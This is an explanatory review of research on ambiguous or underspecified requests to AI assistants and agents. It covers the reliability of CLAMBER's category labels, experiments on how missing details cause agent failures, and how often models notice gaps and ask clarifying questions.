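To check the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues recruited eight language experts through online platforms, gave them a trial of 50 items and kept the five who passed. Four experts reviewed each item and the fifth consolidated their verdicts. The reviewers saw the query, its ambiguity label and, for ambiguous queries, the clarifying question. They judged whether the label was right and whether the question would resolve the ambiguity. They discussed any item they disagreed on, and the team discarded it if significant disagreement remained. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many items the team discarded.

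The "ambiguity label" appears to be the yes-or-no judgement, since Zhang and colleagues use the term that way when they describe the data. They don't mention the category when they describe the experts' instructions. An expert may well have noticed and corrected a wrong category, but the procedure did not require this. The experts also saw an existing answer before giving their verdicts, so those verdicts were not independent labels.

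Two of the researchers then reviewed 400 items, 50 from each of CLAMBER's eight categories, and found 92.4% of the ambiguity labels correct on average. About 30 labels were still wrong after the experts' review. The 92.4% figure also covers only whether a query is ambiguous, so the gift request would presumably still have counted as correct if it had been filed under "where" by mistake.

Zhang and colleagues report one agreement coefficient, a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.70 "for all ambiguity categories in our taxonomy". It comes from a later experiment in which three people judged clarifying questions that language models had written, so it does not measure agreement on the categories. Because the judges could see each query's category, they could agree closely about the questions even if they would have chosen different categories.

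Neither the paper nor the documentation of the public dataset gives an agreement coefficient for the category labels. Nobody can calculate one from the released data, because the fields Zhang and colleagues list include a single category for each query and no record of individual labellers' choices. The labels *who*, *where*, *when* and *what* therefore rest on the team's own sorting.

### A worked example of agreement

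CLAMBER's category counts can be used to calculate how often two people would agree by chance. If two people labeled the 3,283 ambiguous queries independently and at random, each using the categories in CLAMBER's proportions, both would pick "task-specific" for about 15% of the queries (0.382 × 0.382). Adding the equivalent figures for the other categories gives the overall rate of chance agreement.

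| Category | Queries | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | 1,255 | 0.382 | 0.146 |
| Temporal | 779 | 0.237 | 0.056 |
| Personal | 762 | 0.232 | 0.054 |
| Spatial | 487 | 0.148 | 0.022 |
| Total | 3,283 | 1 | 0.278 |

Chance agreement is about 0.28. If the two people actually agreed on 80% of the queries (a made-up figure), Cohen's kappa would be:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.28) / (1 − 0.28) ≈ 0.72

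The same 80% agreement would be less impressive for a simpler decision. If annotators only had to say whether each gap was task-specific, chance agreement would be 0.53 and kappa would be 0.58. *SQuARe* (2023), a dataset of sensitive questions, reports a more extreme case. On one of the judgments, all annotators agreed in 98% of cases but alpha was only 0.13, presumably because almost every item had the same answer.

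Kappa can also be respectable when one category doesn't work. Suppose two people label 100 queries in roughly CLAMBER's proportions. One labels 15 of them spatial, the other labels those 15 task-specific, and they agree about the remaining 85. Kappa is 0.78, although they have not agreed on a single spatial gap. For this reason, *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends examining disagreement class by class as well as reporting a coefficient with a confidence interval. If the hypothetical kappa of 0.72 came from a sample of 200 queries, its 95% interval would run from roughly 0.65 to 0.80.

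### Why discarding disputed items flatters the labels

Suppose two people label 100 queries and agree on 80. They discuss the other 20, settle 12 and discard 8. The published dataset has 92 queries with one label each and doesn't show that the two people initially disagreed on 12 of them. If someone later calculates the initial agreement on the remaining queries, it is 80 out of 92, or 87%. Kappa has risen from 0.72 to about 0.82, though neither person has become better at applying the categories. An assistant would still have to handle requests like the 8 they discarded.

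In *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026), two authors labelled 80 queries as clear or ambiguous. The set contained 20 ambiguous queries, 40 clear ones chosen at random and 20 clear ones from a group set aside as hard. The two disagreed on only four queries, for a kappa of 0.875. All four were among the 20 hard ones, so without that group they would have agreed perfectly.

Annotators for *SQuARe* worked through ambiguous cases in several rounds when labelling responses to the sensitive questions. Over these rounds, alpha fell from 0.51 to 0.28, and the share of cases with unanimous agreement fell from 68% to 46%.

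Most disagreements may not be careless mistakes, which would make discarding the disputed items more harmful. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), a competition on learning from annotators' disagreements, describes a set of tweets for which researchers had identified the probable reason for each disagreement. Carelessness accounted for less than 1% of the disagreements, too little information in the tweet for around 15%, ambiguous text for 20% and subjective judgement for over 65%. CLAMBER is about missing information and ambiguity, so its disputed items may have been among its most informative. The leading systems in the competition were less accurate on items with more disagreement, which suggests that a benchmark without such items is easier for models too.

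A team can keep disputed items without treating one answer as the right one. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) separates questions with an alpha below 0.667, a threshold Krippendorff suggested, and compares a model's answers on them with the full distribution of human answers. For the gift request, six people in ten might choose "personal" and four "task-specific". A model that split its answers between those two labels would then get some credit.

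### Agreement on similar labels elsewhere

The labels closest to "when" and "where" come from *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021). Three people judged whether the answer to a question depended on when someone asked it or, for other questions, on where, and could answer yes, no or maybe. Zhang and Choi made the place questions by deleting a place name from existing questions. Although somebody had thought each name worth including, people still disagreed about whether some of the answers depended on place. "When were electric trains introduced" split the vote because it can be about the world or about one country. Zhang and Choi discarded questions with a split vote or a majority for "maybe", which made up 11% of the data.

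Annotators for *SQuARe* labeled each question as one of five kinds of sensitive question, as "non-sensitive", or as "cannot decide". Full agreement ranged from 28% for ethical questions to 60% for questions that ask for a prediction. When the team merged the five kinds into one, agreement rose to 64%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about which kind of sensitive question it was rather than whether it was sensitive.

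*Rules, Resources, and Restrictions* (2026) sorted requests for information into 20 categories by what the person wanted to find out. An outside assessor relabelled 147 of the requests, including at least one from every category. The assessor could see the task behind each request, because the researchers had found this context essential for interpreting the requests. CLAMBER's labellers had no comparable context for requests like the one for gifts.

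In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), professional linguists looked for ambiguous sentences in meeting summaries and assigned each sentence a type. Partly to ensure high agreement, the team then had two experts review the answers and make the final decision. The main agreement coefficient covers only whether a sentence is ambiguous.

| Source | What people decided | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
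| Zhang and Choi | Whether an answer depends on time | 0.62 (Fleiss' kappa) |
| Zhang and Choi | Whether an answer depends on place | 0.56 (Fleiss' kappa) |
| *SQuARe* | Which of seven options fits a question | 0.45 (Krippendorff's alpha) |
| *Rules, Resources, and Restrictions* | Which of 20 categories fits a request, given its context | 0.84 (Cohen's kappa) |
| Lee and colleagues | Which of four classes fits a query, based on logical conflict | 0.81 (Cohen's kappa) |
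| *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* | Whether a sentence is ambiguous | About 0.73 (Cohen's kappa) |
| *A Small Model Asks Better* | Whether a query is ambiguous | 0.875 (Cohen's kappa) |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two labellers. The coefficients are not strictly comparable because the tasks, samples and formulas differ. James also warns against fixed cut-offs for interpreting them, which not all researchers accept and which work poorly for subjective tasks.

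Context and familiarity with the scheme probably affect agreement more than the number of categories does. The scheme with 20 categories has one of the highest figures, but its assessor could see each person's task, and the two people who reached 0.81 had helped to devise their own scheme. The results for time and place are the most relevant to CLAMBER, and both fall below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.667. Independent labellers who saw only the request might reach a kappa of about 0.5 to 0.8 on the four categories. The lower half of that range seems likelier if many requests in the sample have several gaps, because each labeller would have to choose one.

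### Whether models can recover the labels

Without a second set of human labels, researchers can still test the categories by checking whether a model can predict them. Jiang, Tang and colleagues did this in *TIPS* (2026) with 3,200 CLAMBER queries. The nine possible labels were CLAMBER's eight categories and "none" for clear queries. They used 2,240 queries for training, 320 for choosing settings and 640 for testing, and repeated the experiment with five random splits.

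Jiang and colleagues' method uses a language model's internal state before the model starts to answer. As the model reads a query, it computes a long list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). They treat each list as the coordinates of a point, so a query becomes a cloud of points, and describe the cloud's shape with seven numbers. Three describe how the points join into one group as the distance allowed between neighbours increases, and four describe any loops that form along the way. A simple statistical classifier learns to predict the label from those seven numbers.

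They compared this with a classifier that used the activity of seven selected neurons, and with prompting the model to name the label. The score is macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the nine labels. Guessing evenly among the labels would score around 10.

| Method | Average macro-F1 over eight models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the cloud | 39.4 | 37.1 to 42.0 |
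| Seven neurons | 36.6 | 34.1 to 41.8 |
| Prompt with definitions only | 32.2 | 13.8 to 44.5 |
| Prompt with labelled examples | 35.8 | 26.8 to 44.0 |
| Prompt with labelled examples and reasoning | 33.8 | 19.7 to 45.3 |

All these scores are well above chance but far from reliable. The prompts with definitions come closest to what a second human labeller would do, since the model reads a description of each category and applies it. The best model scored only 44.5 with these prompts. The eight models are open-weight and have 8 to 70 billion parameters, so a stronger model might do better.

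The averages also combine very different results for different categories. With the cloud method, recall was 100% for every model in the contradiction category, 90% to 97.5% in the semantic category and 66% to 81% in the lexical one. The classifier confused the personal, spatial, temporal and task-specific categories with one another and with the lexical and unfamiliar categories. It recognised only 27% to 33% of the queries labelled clear in CLAMBER and reported a problem in the rest.

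Recall is high for some categories, so the overall F1 score of 39.4 probably reflects much lower scores for others. If the contradiction and semantic categories both had F1 scores of about 90, the other seven labels would have to average about 25.

These results show that the four categories aren't so obvious from the wording that any reasonable method will recover them, but they don't prove that the categories are badly defined. Seven numbers from one layer of a model leave out a lot of information, and Jiang and colleagues got higher accuracy when they combined all the layers. Wrong labels in the test set would also lower the score of a classifier that had learned the categories perfectly.

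A high classifier score would not have shown that the labels were right. The contradiction queries come from a template with a distinctive opening, and their clear counterparts use a different one, so a classifier can get every contradiction query right by recognising the template, without detecting a contradiction. Within the four categories, if most personal queries were instructions from Dolly and most temporal ones were factual questions from AmbigQA, a classifier could likewise separate many of them by style alone. It could also learn to reproduce systematic labelling mistakes, including GPT-4's.

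High agreement between people has the same limitation. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a study of how research teams check their labels, treats reliability (whether repeated labelling gives the same result) as necessary but not sufficient for validity (whether the labels capture what they are supposed to). James adds that oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement. For example, two people told to file every question about a sporting event under "when" would agree almost perfectly, even if some askers had left out which team they meant.

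Agreement on labels does not establish that they are valid, as CLAMBER's yes-or-no labels show. CLAMBER reports that 92.4% of a sample were correct by its own definition, whereas Lee and colleagues, using logical conflict as the test, reclassified about a third of the ambiguous questions they examined from AmbigNQ. A direct test of the category labels' validity would be to supply the detail that a label marks as missing and see whether the response then suits the person who asked.

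## What people leave out, and which gaps make tasks fail

The most common gaps in requests aren't necessarily the most harmful. People asking for gift ideas for their mother rarely mention her shoe size, and the omission seldom makes the suggestions worse. An unmentioned nut allergy is much rarer, but an assistant that orders pralines without knowing about it could do real harm.

Researchers can find which details people often leave out by observing what they write, and which omissions do the most harm by adding or removing a detail in a request and comparing the results. Neither method alone shows what people would want an assistant to ask. Someone may leave out a detail because any choice will do, and an assistant may fail a test over a detail that the person would have left to it. CLAMBER's counts don't show how often people leave details out or how much harm this does, because Zhang and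 colleagues chose which queries to include and did not test whether the missing details led to worse answers.

### Categories drawn from failed tasks

*LHAW*, by researchers at the AI data company Scale AI, identifies four recurring kinds of missing information that made AI agents fail or give inconsistent results. The researchers found them by studying 33 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark in which an agent works for a simulated software company. The last column of this table gives the CLAMBER category that would probably apply to each.

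| LHAW category | What is unclear | Example | Probable CLAMBER category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | Write the summary. | "What", or "who" if the intended reader is missing |
| Constraint | Rules, limits or methods | List top customers. | "What", or "when" if a date range is missing |
| Input | Which file, system or data to use | Use the latest dataset. | "What", or "where" if a file path counts as a place |
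| Context | Background knowledge, such as jargon or business rules | Send the report to the team. | "What", or "who" if the recipient is missing |

The researchers divide these categories into 17 finer types. Only one, which covers time ranges and deadlines, clearly belongs under "who", "where" or "when". Another is called "location", but it mostly covers file paths and web addresses. None covers the tastes, skills or circumstances of the person asking. Nearly all the other types, including file formats, rounding, sorting methods, version numbers and abbreviations, would fall under "what".

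The mapping also fails in the other direction, because a missing person could be a gap in the goal (who will read the summary) or in the context (which team should get the report). The setting partly explains the large share of "what" gaps, since an employee formatting a spreadsheet has less reason to mention personal tastes than someone buying a present.

### How the details were removed

To measure what a missing detail costs, the LHAW researchers began with complete tasks that agents could do at least in part. A language model marked each segment of the instructions that could come out, such as a file name or a threshold, and gave it two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. *Criticality* estimates whether the task would fail if the agent used a wrong value. *Guessability* estimates whether the agent could recover the right value by itself. The two scores give each segment a priority:

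priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

If a task requires a particular name for the output file, that name has a priority of 1, because a wrong name fails the task and the agent cannot guess the right one. An equally critical input file that the agent might find by listing a folder's contents has a priority of 0.5. A detail that the agent can certainly infer has a priority of 0, however important it is.

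The model then rewrote the instructions by deleting a detail, making it vague or making it generic. For example, if a task asked for sky-blue header cells in a spreadsheet and gave the exact colour code, the rewrite could leave out the colour, ask for "a specific shade of blue" or ask for "an appropriate color". In a trial on TheAgentCompany, agents always failed 173 of the vague variants and 146 of the variants with deletions, from a similar number of candidates. The researchers suggest that a phrase like "the file" encourages agents to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas a deletion may make the gap easier to notice. The final benchmark uses deletion, so it may understate the problem for people who write vaguely.

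Agents then attempted each variant several times. If every attempt failed, the researchers called the variant *outcome-critical*. If some attempts succeeded but the results differed, it was *divergent*, and if the agents reliably succeeded anyway, it was *benign*. They discarded variants in which the deletion had created a different but complete task. For example, deleting the age range from a request for users aged 18 to 34 can turn it into a request for all users.

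Of the benchmark's 285 variants, 100 come from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, 100 from SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software, and 85 from TheAgentCompany. The researchers chose the mix of outcome-critical, divergent and benign variants, so the overall failure rate does not measure how often an omission makes a real task fail.

### What the missing details cost agents

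The agents ran on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that have since been replaced. They attempted every variant with and without a tool for asking questions of a simulated user, which had the original instructions. An agent succeeded on a variant if at least one of three attempts passed. Each pair of figures in the table gives the success rate without the question tool, then with it, averaged over the models.

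| Benchmark | Complete instructions | Goal missing | Constraint missing | Input missing | Context missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (5 models) | 96% | 43% → 70% | 33% → 72% | 40% → 76% | 83% → 87% |
| TheAgentCompany (5 models) | 60% | 31% → 39% | 43% → 48% | 30% → 31% | No variants |
| SWE-Bench Pro (4 models) | 91% | 61% → 71% | 75% → 77% | 84% → 91% | 81% → 92% |

Missing details clearly hurt performance, and asking questions recovered much of the loss on MCP-Atlas. The most damaging gap varied by benchmark. It was missing constraints on MCP-Atlas and missing goals on SWE-Bench Pro, while missing goals and missing inputs were about equally damaging on TheAgentCompany. Missing context appeared harmless on MCP-Atlas, but only 12 variants there had such a gap, judging by the percentages. Many variants also had two details removed and count toward the results for both categories.

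Some of the smaller differences must come from chance or from the extra instructions that accompanied the tool, because they appeared even when the model asked nothing. On SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question, yet with the tool available its success rate was 8 points lower for missing constraints and 17 points higher for missing context. GPT-5.2, which asked in 81% of its runs there, gained between 17 and 26 points in every category.

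Those extra instructions warned agents that the task might lack critical information and that an automatic grader would look for exact answers. The results therefore show how much questions can help when an agent is already looking for a gap. Even then, a model that judged the conversations found badly targeted questions in 41% of the runs where agents asked any, and in 58% of such runs that failed.

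An answer can also come too late to help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing detail themselves at set points in the agent's work on 84 of the LHAW variants. On MCP-Atlas, agents with a missing goal succeeded 40% of the time if they never received it. They succeeded 78% of the time if it arrived a tenth of the way through, 50% if it arrived at 30%, and 39% if it arrived at 70%. By that last point, an agent may have done most of the work for the wrong product.

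Gulati and colleagues found that agents missing an input succeeded 46% of the time when they got an answer early, 36% when they got it 30% or 50% of the way through the task, and 33% when they got none. The researchers describe missing inputs as recoverable until about halfway, but most of the benefit had gone by 30%. Their results for constraints differ sharply from those in the table. Missing constraints did the most harm in the full set, but in their MCP-Atlas sample, agents succeeded 12% of the time with or without the constraint. Some categories in the sample had very few cases, and the contrast suggests that how harmful a gap appears depends heavily on which tasks represent it.

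The benchmarks also grade against the original instructions, not a person's satisfaction. Without the colour code, an agent that chooses a slightly different blue for the header cells would presumably fail, although many people would be content with any pale blue. LHAW did test how agents respond to the apparent value of a person's time, using one model on MCP-Atlas. The model asked 266 questions in 300 runs when the user was described as a supervisor waiting to help, but only 124 when the user was described as a busy executive. With fewer questions, it kept about two-thirds of the benefit, measured by partial progress on the tasks. A model played the user, so the experiment could not show whether a real executive would have welcomed the questions.

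### What people leave to the listener

A program chose all of those deletions. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied what people leave out on their own. A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and an instruction into a robot's movements.

Xu and Wu showed fifty students videos of a robot doing 15 household-style tasks and asked them to write what they would say to another person to get the same result. They asked for instructions to a person in case the students became unnaturally literal when addressing a robot. Xu and Wu then divided each task into events, each with an action, an object and a destination. For each part, they recorded whether the instruction stated it directly, relied on the scene to identify it (as in "the bin on the left") or omitted it.

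| Events in the task | Average words | Stated directly | Left to the scene | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.1 | 89% | 6% | 5% |
| Two | 12.7 | 58% | 28% | 14% |
| Three or more | 15.8 | 27% | 47% | 26% |

People gave only slightly longer instructions for longer tasks. They folded several movements into one phrase, such as "Put all the fruit in the bowl", or stated only the purpose, such as "I need room on this table". When the whole task had a purpose that was easy to name, 55% of instructions described the purpose instead of an action or a result. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) similarly concludes that omissions in requests to assistants are not random, because people often leave out what seems obvious to them.

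Xu and Wu then tested three robot models on 120 simulated tasks, changing the instructions but not the tasks. The best model succeeded 38% of the time with fully explicit instructions. This is how far its success rate fell with other kinds of instruction:

| Change to the explicit instruction | Fall in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Identify things by reference to the scene | 2.8 |
| State the result instead of the action | 4.5 |
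| Group several movements under one verb | 7.6 |
| Describe the objects as a set ("all the yellow objects") | 10.4 |
| Leave out the objects and destinations | 11.1 |
| State only the purpose | 15.2 |

Across the study's three models, each part left to the scene lowered scores by 1.0 to 1.6 points, and each omitted part lowered them by 3.6 to 4.8. In tasks with three or more events, people left 4.7 of every ten parts to the scene and omitted 2.6. Multiplying these figures gives a rough estimate of the total loss for every ten parts: about 5 to 8 points from parts left to the scene and 9 to 12 from omitted parts, although omissions were less frequent. This assumes that the losses add up and that the students' 15 tasks resemble the other 105, but it shows why counting gaps is a poor way to decide which ones to ask about.

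How much a gap matters also depends on the listener. A person asked to clear a table would usually do it, while the robot often failed even when given every detail. Its success rate rose when it was given the same explicit commands one at a time, so some of its failures were not caused by missing information.

The missing destination in Xu and Wu's study fits CLAMBER's "where" category. But they removed objects and destinations together, so their results don't isolate the effect of a spatial gap. None of their categories corresponds to "who", or to "when" in the sense of a date.

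### Questions that rely on a picture

People also leave things unsaid when they can show them. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) collected 86,052 questions with images from nine Korean online communities and kept 653. In one, a person asks "How do I remove this?" beside a picture of a metal fitting left on a ceiling. GPT-5.1, with access to web search, rewrote each question to name the objects and the situation, and three people checked the rewrites. Models then answered both versions, and a judge model scored the answers against a checklist based on an answer from the community.

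All six models that Choi and colleagues tested on both versions scored higher on the explicit one, by 7.8 to 21.7 points out of 100. GPT-5 rose from 48.0 to 57.6, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano from 21.2 to 43.0. With web search, GPT-5 scored 55.6 on the original questions, still slightly below its score on the explicit ones. In a pilot with 100 English questions, the gains were only 3.2 to 6.6 points.

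These gains don't directly measure what a clarifying question could add. In one rewrite, "those 3 baby dragons" became three dragons from a named quest in the game *Genshin Impact*. The person asking could have named the game. Other rewrites describe what is visible in the picture, such as the white hook hanging from the ceiling. The model should recognise the hook itself, and wouldn't need to ask about it if its vision were good enough.

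The collection also doesn't show how common each of CLAMBER's categories is. Choi and colleagues excluded questions about preferences, requests for personal advice without clear criteria, and questions whose answers depend on the current time. These exclusions made the answers easier to grade, but they also removed many "who" and "when" gaps. The researchers then dropped questions that earlier models answered well, which would have removed many harmless gaps. Most of the remaining gaps are missing names and descriptions, which would fall under "what" in CLAMBER, or under "semantic" when the problem is an unclear "this".

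### What researchers add on a second attempt

The four categories fare somewhat better in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, which combines observation with removal. Three junior researchers used a research agent for their own work for two weeks. When a report disappointed them, they rewrote the query and tried again. As in the Bing study by Zamani and colleagues, the additions reveal what the first attempt lacked. Of 203 pairs of first and final queries, 176 contained new information:

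- *Scope*, such as a time, place, population or field, was missing from 45% of the 176 first attempts.
- *Terminology*, meaning a precise technical term or name, was missing from 37%.
- *Preferences* about the answer, such as its format or the criteria for a comparison, were missing from 33%.

About a fifth of the queries lacked more than one of these. Scope includes "when", "where" and some of "who", so CLAMBER's named categories may describe a good share of these gaps. The study doesn't report times, places and populations separately, and it covers only three people. It also counts only gaps that somebody noticed and repaired, so a gap would not appear in the data if the report seemed satisfactory but was about the wrong population.

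The team then tested how each kind of gap affected report quality. GPT-5.4 mini took complete queries from three existing benchmarks and removed scope or preferences, or replaced technical terms with generic ones, and two team members checked the results. Another model tried to distinguish these queries from the junior researchers' real first attempts and was right 58% and 54% of the time in two trials, so the artificial versions looked fairly natural. The table gives report quality out of 100, averaged over three agents.

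| Benchmark | Complete query | No preferences | No scope | Generic terms | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | 75 | 65 | 59 | 55 | 28 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | 48 | 47 | 43 | 44 | 30 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 43 | 42 | 39 | 34 | 24 |

One example query was about the benefits and risks of an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, the agent wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 83 to 42. The report could still be accurate, and the agents' citations generally supported their claims about as often as they did with the full queries, so a reader would have had little warning that the report answered a different question.

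Missing preferences were nearly as frequent as missing terms but usually lowered scores much less (the larger drop on ResearchQA comes from only 27 queries). The smaller effect may partly reflect the scoring, which mainly checks whether a report covers the right material. A report at the wrong level or in an unusable format could score well and still be useless to the person who wanted it.

The agents seldom asked about any of this, and their instructions didn't warn them of gaps. Even with all three changes, two of the agents asked in no more than 2% of runs, while GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18%. Depending on the agent and benchmark, they stated an assumption in 6% to 51% of runs and showed no awareness of a gap in 48% to 93%. When only the scope was missing, no agent asked in more than 1.7% of runs, although scope was the detail the junior researchers had most often needed to add. Reports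 with a stated assumption tended to lose more quality than reports by agents that noticed nothing, but the assumptions may not be the cause, since agents may notice mainly the worst gaps.

### Missing facts about the person

Workplace files, robot commands and research queries contain few facts about the person asking, so these experiments show little about how much harm a "who" gap can do. Conversations about health provide better evidence. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), which examines how people seek health information from chatbots, notes that patients generally don't give every necessary detail in their first message, partly because they don't know which details matter. In one recurring pattern, someone asks how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentions that a clinician has called it genetic and not something they can act on. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites earlier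 evidence that much of chatbots' poor performance in simulated health scenarios was due to people's difficulty in providing context.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) comes closer to measuring the harm these gaps cause. It compares safety ratings for advice from real conversations in four countries, with and without the health profile each user had built up in earlier chats. One person in Nigeria received advice to eat ordinary healthy foods. The advice scored 7 for safety when judged alone and 1, the lowest score, when judged with the profile. This was one of four extreme cases picked out in the study, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. More broadly, the study found that the profile reveals whether advice puts a particular user at risk, while the severity of the possible harm is largely clear from the advice itself.

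An assistant might therefore recognise from its draft that a mistake would be serious, and ask before sending it. From the label "who", it would know to ask about the person, but not whether to ask about allergies, kidney disease or pregnancy.

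## How well models notice and ask about each kind of gap

To ask a good clarifying question, an assistant must notice a gap, choose to ask instead of answering, and pick the right detail to ask about. Models that do one of these well often do another badly.

### CLAMBER's test results

Zhang and colleagues tested five models on CLAMBER in 2024. ChatGPT, then running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, did best. The others were three versions of Llama 2 and a similar open model called Vicuna. All five are now far behind current models, so their scores are mostly of historical interest, but the benchmark is still in use. *CLAIM* (2026), for example, uses it as one of three tests and finds that models without special training do well on some measures and poorly on others.

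Each model received four kinds of prompt, with or without two example queries, and with or without an analysis of the query's ambiguity. Every prompt let the model either answer or ask a clarifying question. A model got credit for asking about an ambiguous query or answering a clear one.

Half of the queries in the whole test were ambiguous, so guessing would score 50%. ChatGPT averaged 54% over the four prompts, and the other models averaged between 46% and 52%. Analysing the query first raised ChatGPT's accuracy from 54% to 57%. Giving it two examples without analysis lowered its accuracy from 54% to 52%, and it needed about 12 examples to score higher than it did with none.

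With two examples, its accuracy was 65.40% for task-specific gaps, 68.77% for personal, 65.00% for temporal and 63.10% for spatial. These figures are above the overall average but below the 80% a model would have scored by calling every query clear, since the test for each category combined 200 ambiguous queries with the same 800 clear ones. Llama 2's largest version erred toward calling queries ambiguous. Without examples or analysis, it scored about 21% in each category, close to the 20% it would have got by questioning every query.

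Zhang and colleagues describe the test inconsistently in two places. They give the sample as 3,600 queries, but the counts they describe add up to 3,200. They also write that the category results come from prompts with examples and analysis, but the table's heading is for prompts without analysis. The heading is probably right about ChatGPT, because its figures reappear almost unchanged in an appendix table for prompts without analysis. The other models' figures don't match that table.

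The four categories share the same clear queries, so any difference in accuracy between categories must come from the 200 ambiguous ones. The published accuracy and F1 scores are enough to estimate how many queries of each kind ChatGPT questioned. This estimate assumes that F1 is a plain average of the scores for ambiguous and clear queries. Zhang and colleagues say they weighted the average by class size, but a weighted average could not be as low as the figures they published.

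| ChatGPT's prompt | Personal | Spatial | Temporal | Task-specific | Clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, no analysis | 65% | 62% | 77% | 64% | 54% |
| No examples, with analysis | 29% | 24% | 28% | 36% | 27% |
| Two examples, no analysis | 43% | 15% | 25% | 27% | 25% |

When the prompt included two examples, ChatGPT questioned queries with personal gaps noticeably more often than clear queries, those with temporal or task-specific gaps about as often, and those with spatial gaps less often. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT does exceptionally well on personal gaps and struggles with time and place, but without examples or analysis it did best on time. The ambiguous example in their printed prompt asks for Mother's Day gift ideas and lacks personal information, so it may have led ChatGPT to look for personal gaps. ChatGPT did worst on spatial gaps with all three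 prompts, but the rest of the ranking depended on the prompt.

### Naming the gap and aiming the question

CLAMBER's main test requires only a yes-or-no answer, so it doesn't measure whether a model can identify which category a gap belongs to. When Jiang and colleagues tested this, no model they prompted scored above about 45 out of 100. Newer models have done better on an easier version of the task. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) planted three ambiguities in each of a set of business problems, gave models a list of possible types, and required them to name exactly three, so the models never had to decide whether anything was missing. GPT-5.1 got 88% of its choices right. All four models tested were nearly perfect at spotting inconsistent information and imprecise definitions, but uneven on the other types.

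CLAMBER examines what models ask about. ChatGPT wrote its best questions when given two examples that included analysis, and human judges found 53% of those questions helpful. Zhang and colleagues took 50 unhelpful questions from each category and sorted them by fault. In the four categories of missing information, an average of 52.25% were about the wrong aspect of the query. The rest were too vague, asked for needless detail, or weren't in the required format. If the 53% figure also holds for these four categories, roughly a quarter of ChatGPT's questions in them were about the wrong aspect.

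Some of those may have been reasonable questions about a different gap, such as the budget for a gift. Others were plainly bad. When someone asked for the steps to buy a new pair of shoes, ChatGPT replied, "Which specific steps are you referring to?"

### Recognising a gap without asking about it

CLAMBER's prompts invite the model to ask for clarification, but most people who type a question into an assistant don't. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) compared what models do when they simply have to answer a question with what they say when asked whether it is ambiguous. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of them ambiguous. None of the models is current, and the paper is inconsistent about which versions of Anthropic's Claude it tested.

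Su and Cardie divide ambiguity into six types, plus "other". The last column shows the CLAMBER category that seems closest.

| Type | Example | Nearest CLAMBER category |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Who was the president? | "When" |
| Locale | When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018? | "Where" |
| Version | Who played Annie? | "What" |
| Scope | Where did fighting happen in WWI? | "What" |
| Identity | Who is Ben Stone? | Lexical |
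| Semantic | What is the flower of the dead in Spanish? | Lexical |

There is no personal type, which makes sense for a collection of factual questions, since the answers rarely depend on who is asking.

When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, all models except GPT-4 recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, they requested clarification on between 0.2% and 4.9% of the ambiguous ones. The contrast is clearest in GPT-4o, which recognised 80% but asked about 0.5%. Su and Cardie suggest that training has taught models not to express uncertainty, because people rate direct answers as more helpful.

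There is a gap between judging and asking, but the judgements don't show that the models reliably know which questions are ambiguous. The same nine models also called between 30% and 68% of the clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o did so with 62%, so much of its apparent skill came from a tendency to call questions ambiguous whether or not they were. The prompt encouraged this by defining an ambiguous question broadly, as one that could refer to different entities, time periods or contexts. GPT-4 had the opposite tendency, flagging only 15% of the ambiguous questions and 6% of the clear ones.

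The low rate of asking also depends on the prompt. GPT-3.5 Turbo asked for clarification on 0.2% of the ambiguous questions here. On CLAMBER, where the prompt offered the choice of asking, a model from the same family did so for more than 60% of ambiguous queries when it had no examples or analysis. The two sets of queries differ, but not by enough to explain this gap. Jiang and colleagues changed models' behaviour without changing the prompt, by adjusting their internal activity as they read a question and responded. On average, this raised the share of responses that withheld an answer from 27% to 51%. Newer models vary widely in how often they ask, even on long tasks. Gulati and colleagues saw GPT-5.2 ask in 52% of sessions and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

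### What background documents do

Many assistants search for relevant documents before they respond. Su and Cardie imitated this by adding passages from Wikipedia. The passages made answers more accurate, but most models asked for clarification less often, and none asked more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from asking for clarification on 2.3% of the ambiguous questions to 0.3%.

The effect on judgement is more complicated. Su and Cardie also tested rewritten versions of the ambiguous questions, with the missing detail filled in. Averaging their results over the ten models gives the share of each kind of question that models called ambiguous:

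| Question | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 62% | 59% |
| The same questions with the detail filled in | 47% | 52% |
| Clear from the start | 49% | 38% |

When given passages, models got better at telling ambiguous questions from unrelated clear ones but worse at noticing whether a needed detail was missing. Adding the detail lowered the share of questions flagged as ambiguous by 15 points without passages, but by only 7 with them. This is probably because the passages for a question like "Who played Annie?" describe several films, even after the question specifies one. Models seem to react more to the variety in the passages than to the gap in the question.

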